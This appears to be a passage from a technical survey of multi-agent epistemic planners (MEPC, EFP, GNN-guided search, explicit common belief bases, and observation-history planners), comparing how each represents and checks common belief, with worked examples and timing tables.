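The goal of the first task is for everybody to commonly believe that agent 1 believes the book is missing. MEPC solved it almost at once. The muddy children task took much longer, even though the planner searched only six states, because each long formula is slow to process.

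In the muddy children example, the modeller has to do the reasoning that makes the puzzle interesting and give MEPC the result as part of the input. The description of the action "the father asks and nobody says yes" includes the effect that if the children commonly believe that at least one of them is muddy, they now commonly believe that at least two are. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, warns that modellers who have to spell out effects on beliefs can easily leave some out or get them wrong.

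Another limit of MEPC is that its C always refers to all the agents, so MEPC cannot express that Ann and Bob commonly believe something that Carol does not believe.

### The whole model

EFP stores the current Kripke model itself, so it needs neither the translation nor the normal form. It checks C p by reachability and computes the product update after each action. Its C operator can refer to any subgroup, and a deeply nested goal needs no larger model than a simple one.

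For each action, the modeller specifies which agents observe it fully, which notice it without seeing the result, and which notice nothing. EFP then builds the event model automatically. Before applying the model, EFP corrects false beliefs that the action would contradict, which again keeps agents from being left with no possible worlds.

Le and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in a locked box. Only Ann has the key. She and Carol are watching the box, but Bob is not. Ann wants to find out which face of the coin is up and wants Bob to know that she has found out, without Carol noticing. The solution is to distract Carol, signal to Bob, open the box and look inside. The description of the initial state uses common knowledge, for example that nobody knows which face is up. EFP constructs a finite model from this description.

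The disadvantage is the size of the models. In one task with two agents and 17 unknown facts, the initial model has 512 worlds. With arrows for both agents between all pairs of worlds, including loops, it has 2 × 512^2 = 524,288 arrows. Actions can enlarge the model further, as the generals' messages do.

Definitions of C also differ. Le and colleagues use the plain transitive closure, but Fabiano, who worked on later versions of EFP, includes level 0. A planner that used Fabiano's definition would reject any plan that depends on a false common belief.

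EFP tries plans in order of length. A second version, PG-EFP, first estimates how far each state is from the goal, using a graph of the effects that actions could have, which ignores conflicts between them. On one task with two agents, two boxes and a plan of six actions, the estimate cut the running time from 278.6 seconds to 4.3. PG-EFP failed on some tasks where an agent must remain ignorant of something, because the estimate is unreliable for negated goals.

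A program can also learn to estimate the distance to a goal. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) used graph neural networks for this, since a Kripke model is a graph. They trained the networks on models from earlier searches, each labelled with its distance to the nearest goal, and then used them to guide *deep*, a new implementation of EFP.

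On 66 unseen problems, the guided search solved 59, while a search in order of length solved 61. The guided search typically examined 64 states instead of 242, but took slightly longer, about 1.0 seconds instead of 0.9. A single network trained on two kinds of task, and tested on those and others, also reduced the number of states, from 389 to 288, but the typical time rose from 1.4 to 4.1 seconds. Briglia and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to their program evaluating one state at a time. A faster network would not make the models themselves any smaller.

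### A formula that refers to itself

In Lorini and Rapion's approach, a group can store an explicit common belief as two formulas per member, without a list of worlds or levels. The explicit common belief introduced earlier, written ▽p, holds exactly when every member's belief base contains both p and the formula ▽p itself. Although this definition refers to ▽p, we can evaluate it without already knowing whether ▽p is true, because we only check whether each base contains the two formulas.

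The bases also determine the agents' arrows. An agent considers a world possible when every formula in the agent's base is true there, unless the modeller has excluded that world from the start. The agent *implicitly* believes whatever is true at all the worlds it considers possible. We can prove by induction that ▽p implies every level of implicit belief in p.

1. Suppose ▽p is true at w. Every base contains p and ▽p, so both are true at every world that any member considers possible. So everybody implicitly believes p, which is level 1.
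2. Suppose level k holds wherever ▽p is true. At every world that a member considers possible from w, ▽p is true, so level k holds there. Everybody therefore believes that level k holds, which is level k + 1.

In effect, ▽p serves as its own invariant for the induction rule. The proof needs no other invariant.

The converse fails. Suppose there are only two worlds, and at both of them each member's base contains only q and "if q, then p". q is true at both worlds, but p is true only at the second. Every member considers only the second world possible, because "if q, then p" is false at the first. So every level of belief in p holds at both worlds. But ▽p is false, because p follows from each member's base without being stored in it.

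For the same reason, explicit common beliefs do not combine automatically. Suppose q and "if q, then p" are both explicit common beliefs. Then every level of implicit belief in p holds, but ▽p is false unless the members add p and ▽p to their bases.

In return, satisfiability is easier to check. Unlike C p, ▽p constrains only what the bases contain, so an algorithm can examine one path at a time. Its memory use grows as the square of the formula's length, which puts the problem in PSPACE instead of EXPTIME. However, the language has no operator for implicit common belief, so it can state any particular level of implicit belief but not all levels at once.

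When a group publicly learns p, every member adds p and then ▽p to their base. Agents who learn p privately add only p. These updates also describe the trusting generals compactly. When Ann sends her order and assumes it will arrive, she adds both formulas to her base. If Bob receives the order, he does the same, and ▽p becomes true. If the enemy catches the messenger, Ann believes ▽p, but it is false.

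Lorini and Rapion apply the update to two robots that meet in a narrow passage and will collide unless both keep to the right or both keep to the left. A robot counts as obedient if it follows a rule whenever it explicitly believes that the rule exists and that the other robot is obedient. Suppose the robots have an explicit common belief that this is what obedience means and that both are obedient. If they then publicly learn that they must keep right, they commonly believe that both will do so.

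This update only adds formulas to belief bases. The logic allows inconsistent beliefs, so if Ann's base already contains "not p", adding p leaves her with no possible world. MEPC's revision could handle this case. Lorini and Rapion offer a logic rather than a planner, so there are no running times to compare.

### What agents have seen

A planner can also avoid storing many worlds by deriving beliefs from observation. Martin Cooper and colleagues introduced an operator for seeing, with which an agent knows p when p is true and the agent sees whether it is. They translate planning tasks in their 2021 logic of joint observation into classical ones, as Muise's method does.

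The planner in *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019) skips the translation and stores only the actual state, as a list of variables and their values. For each agent, the modeller supplies a function that picks out the variables the agent can see. The planner calls these functions only when it checks a formula. In the tests, neither deeper nesting nor more agents slowed it noticeably. To find what is common knowledge, the planner cuts the state down to the variables that every agent sees, then to those that every agent would still see in this smaller state, and so on until nothing changes.

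This works for knowledge of the present, but people also rely on memory. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, therefore store the whole sequence of states so far. An agent believes that a variable still has the value the agent last saw, unless the agent now sees evidence against it. For each agent, a function turns the actual history into the history that agent believes happened, with a blank wherever the agent has no information about a variable.

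In their example, a box contains a number n. Ann and Bob can each look inside, but not at the same time, and each notices when the other looks. A hidden agent can change the number without their noticing. At first n is 2, and the goal is that Ann and Bob commonly believe that n is less than 3. In the plan, Ann looks and stops looking, the hidden agent subtracts 1, and Bob looks. This gives five states, including the initial one.

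| State | Actual n | n in Ann's history | n in Bob's history | n in Bob's history, as Ann imagines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | blank | blank | blank |
| Ann looks | 2 | 2 | blank | blank |
| Ann stops looking | 2 | 2 | blank | blank |
| Hidden agent subtracts 1 | 1 | 2 | blank | blank |
| Bob looks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The planner finds Bob's history as Ann imagines it by applying Bob's function to Ann's history. In her history, n is still 2 when Bob looks, so she believes he has seen 2.

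In the other direction, the planner applies Ann's function to Bob's history. Bob noticed Ann looking, but his history has a blank for n at that moment. In such a case the function uses the next value in the history, which here is 1. Bob therefore believes that Ann believes n is 1, and the history he attributes to her is the same as his own.

### Adding histories until nothing changes

The planner checks common belief by collecting these histories.

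1. Replace the actual history with Ann's and Bob's histories, in which n ends as 2 and as 1.
2. Apply both agents' functions to both histories. This adds one new history, the one in the last column of the table, where n ends as 2.
3. Apply both functions to all three histories. Nothing new appears, so the process stops.

(Hu and colleagues swap the two imagined histories in their appendix but reach the same final set.) In all three histories n ends below 3, so Ann and Bob have common belief that n is below 3. This was never common knowledge, because they never saw the number at the same time.

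We can describe this process in terms of worlds and arrows. Each history is a world, and each agent has exactly one arrow from it, to the history that the agent believes is actual. The process finds all reachable histories. It leaves out the actual history unless an arrow leads there, just as the definition of C leaves out level 0. Applying the same agent's function twice gives the same result as applying it once, so the arrows satisfy KD45.

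Ann and Bob have no common belief about the exact value of n. But Ann believes that they commonly believe n is 2, and Bob believes that they commonly believe n is 1. C does not satisfy negative introspection here, just as it did not after the mumbled invitation, and Hu and colleagues prove only K, D and 4 for it.

The process always stops, because every round except the last adds at least one history and the number of histories is finite. For v variables and a sequence of t states, Hu and colleagues give a limit of 2^(v × t) rounds. The example has three variables (n, whether Ann is looking and whether Bob is looking) and five states, so its limit is 2^15 = 32,768 rounds, although three were enough.

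They tested the planner on 17 tasks, using a simple search that tries shorter plans first. On tasks involving common belief, the process took 1.65 to 3.50 rounds on average and never more than five. No set contained more than 14 histories. The next table shows some of the results. In the first two tasks, Ann and Bob must commonly believe that n is less than 2. In the others, four agents share or lie about a secret, s.

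| Goal | States generated | Length of plan | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (n < 2) | 141 | 4 | 0.09 s |
| C C C (n < 2) | 141 | 4 | 0.26 s |
| C s | 36 | 1 | 0.13 s |
| C C C C s | 36 | 1 | 1.36 s |
| E s, but not C s | 1,474 | 4 | 11.1 s |
| E^2 s, but not C s | 8,997 | 6 | 151.9 s |

Repeating C does not change the goal, since C p and C C p are equivalent here. The planner therefore searches the same states, but takes longer over each one because it collects histories within histories. The last two goals are slow mainly because the planner has to generate more states. The agents can make the secret common belief with one public statement, but reaching level 2 while avoiding common belief takes six actions and requires the planner to generate 250 times as many states.

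In the compact representation, a blank can stand for any number of possible values, even infinitely many, whereas a Kripke model would need a world for each. But a history can contain only one value or a blank. If Ann has learned that n is 1 or 2 but not which, the history cannot record this, and the planner treats "n is less than 3" as unknown. Another limit is that Ann's beliefs depend on the assumption that things she cannot see do not change.

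### Is it the only planner for common belief?

Hu and colleagues say their system is the only planner that can solve problems involving distributed belief and common belief. *Distributed belief* is what a group would believe if its members pooled their information. In this planner, pooling uses the most recent sighting of each variable, so after the plan above Ann and Bob have a distributed belief that n is 1.

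The claim is wrong for common belief alone. MEPC had already solved its missing-book tasks in 2018, in which the agents have to bring about a common belief. EFP also accepts goals with C and can check them in any model it reaches, although Le and colleagues do not identify a test goal that contains C. Neither planner has an operator for distributed belief, so the claim may be right about common and distributed belief combined.

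It is hard to say which planner handles common belief best. Hu and colleagues say they had no existing system to compare with theirs, so they did not run MEPC or EFP on their tasks. The published times come from different tasks on different computers. A fair test would need tasks that all three planners can express, which rules out uncertainty between particular values, common belief in a subgroup, and numbers without an upper limit.
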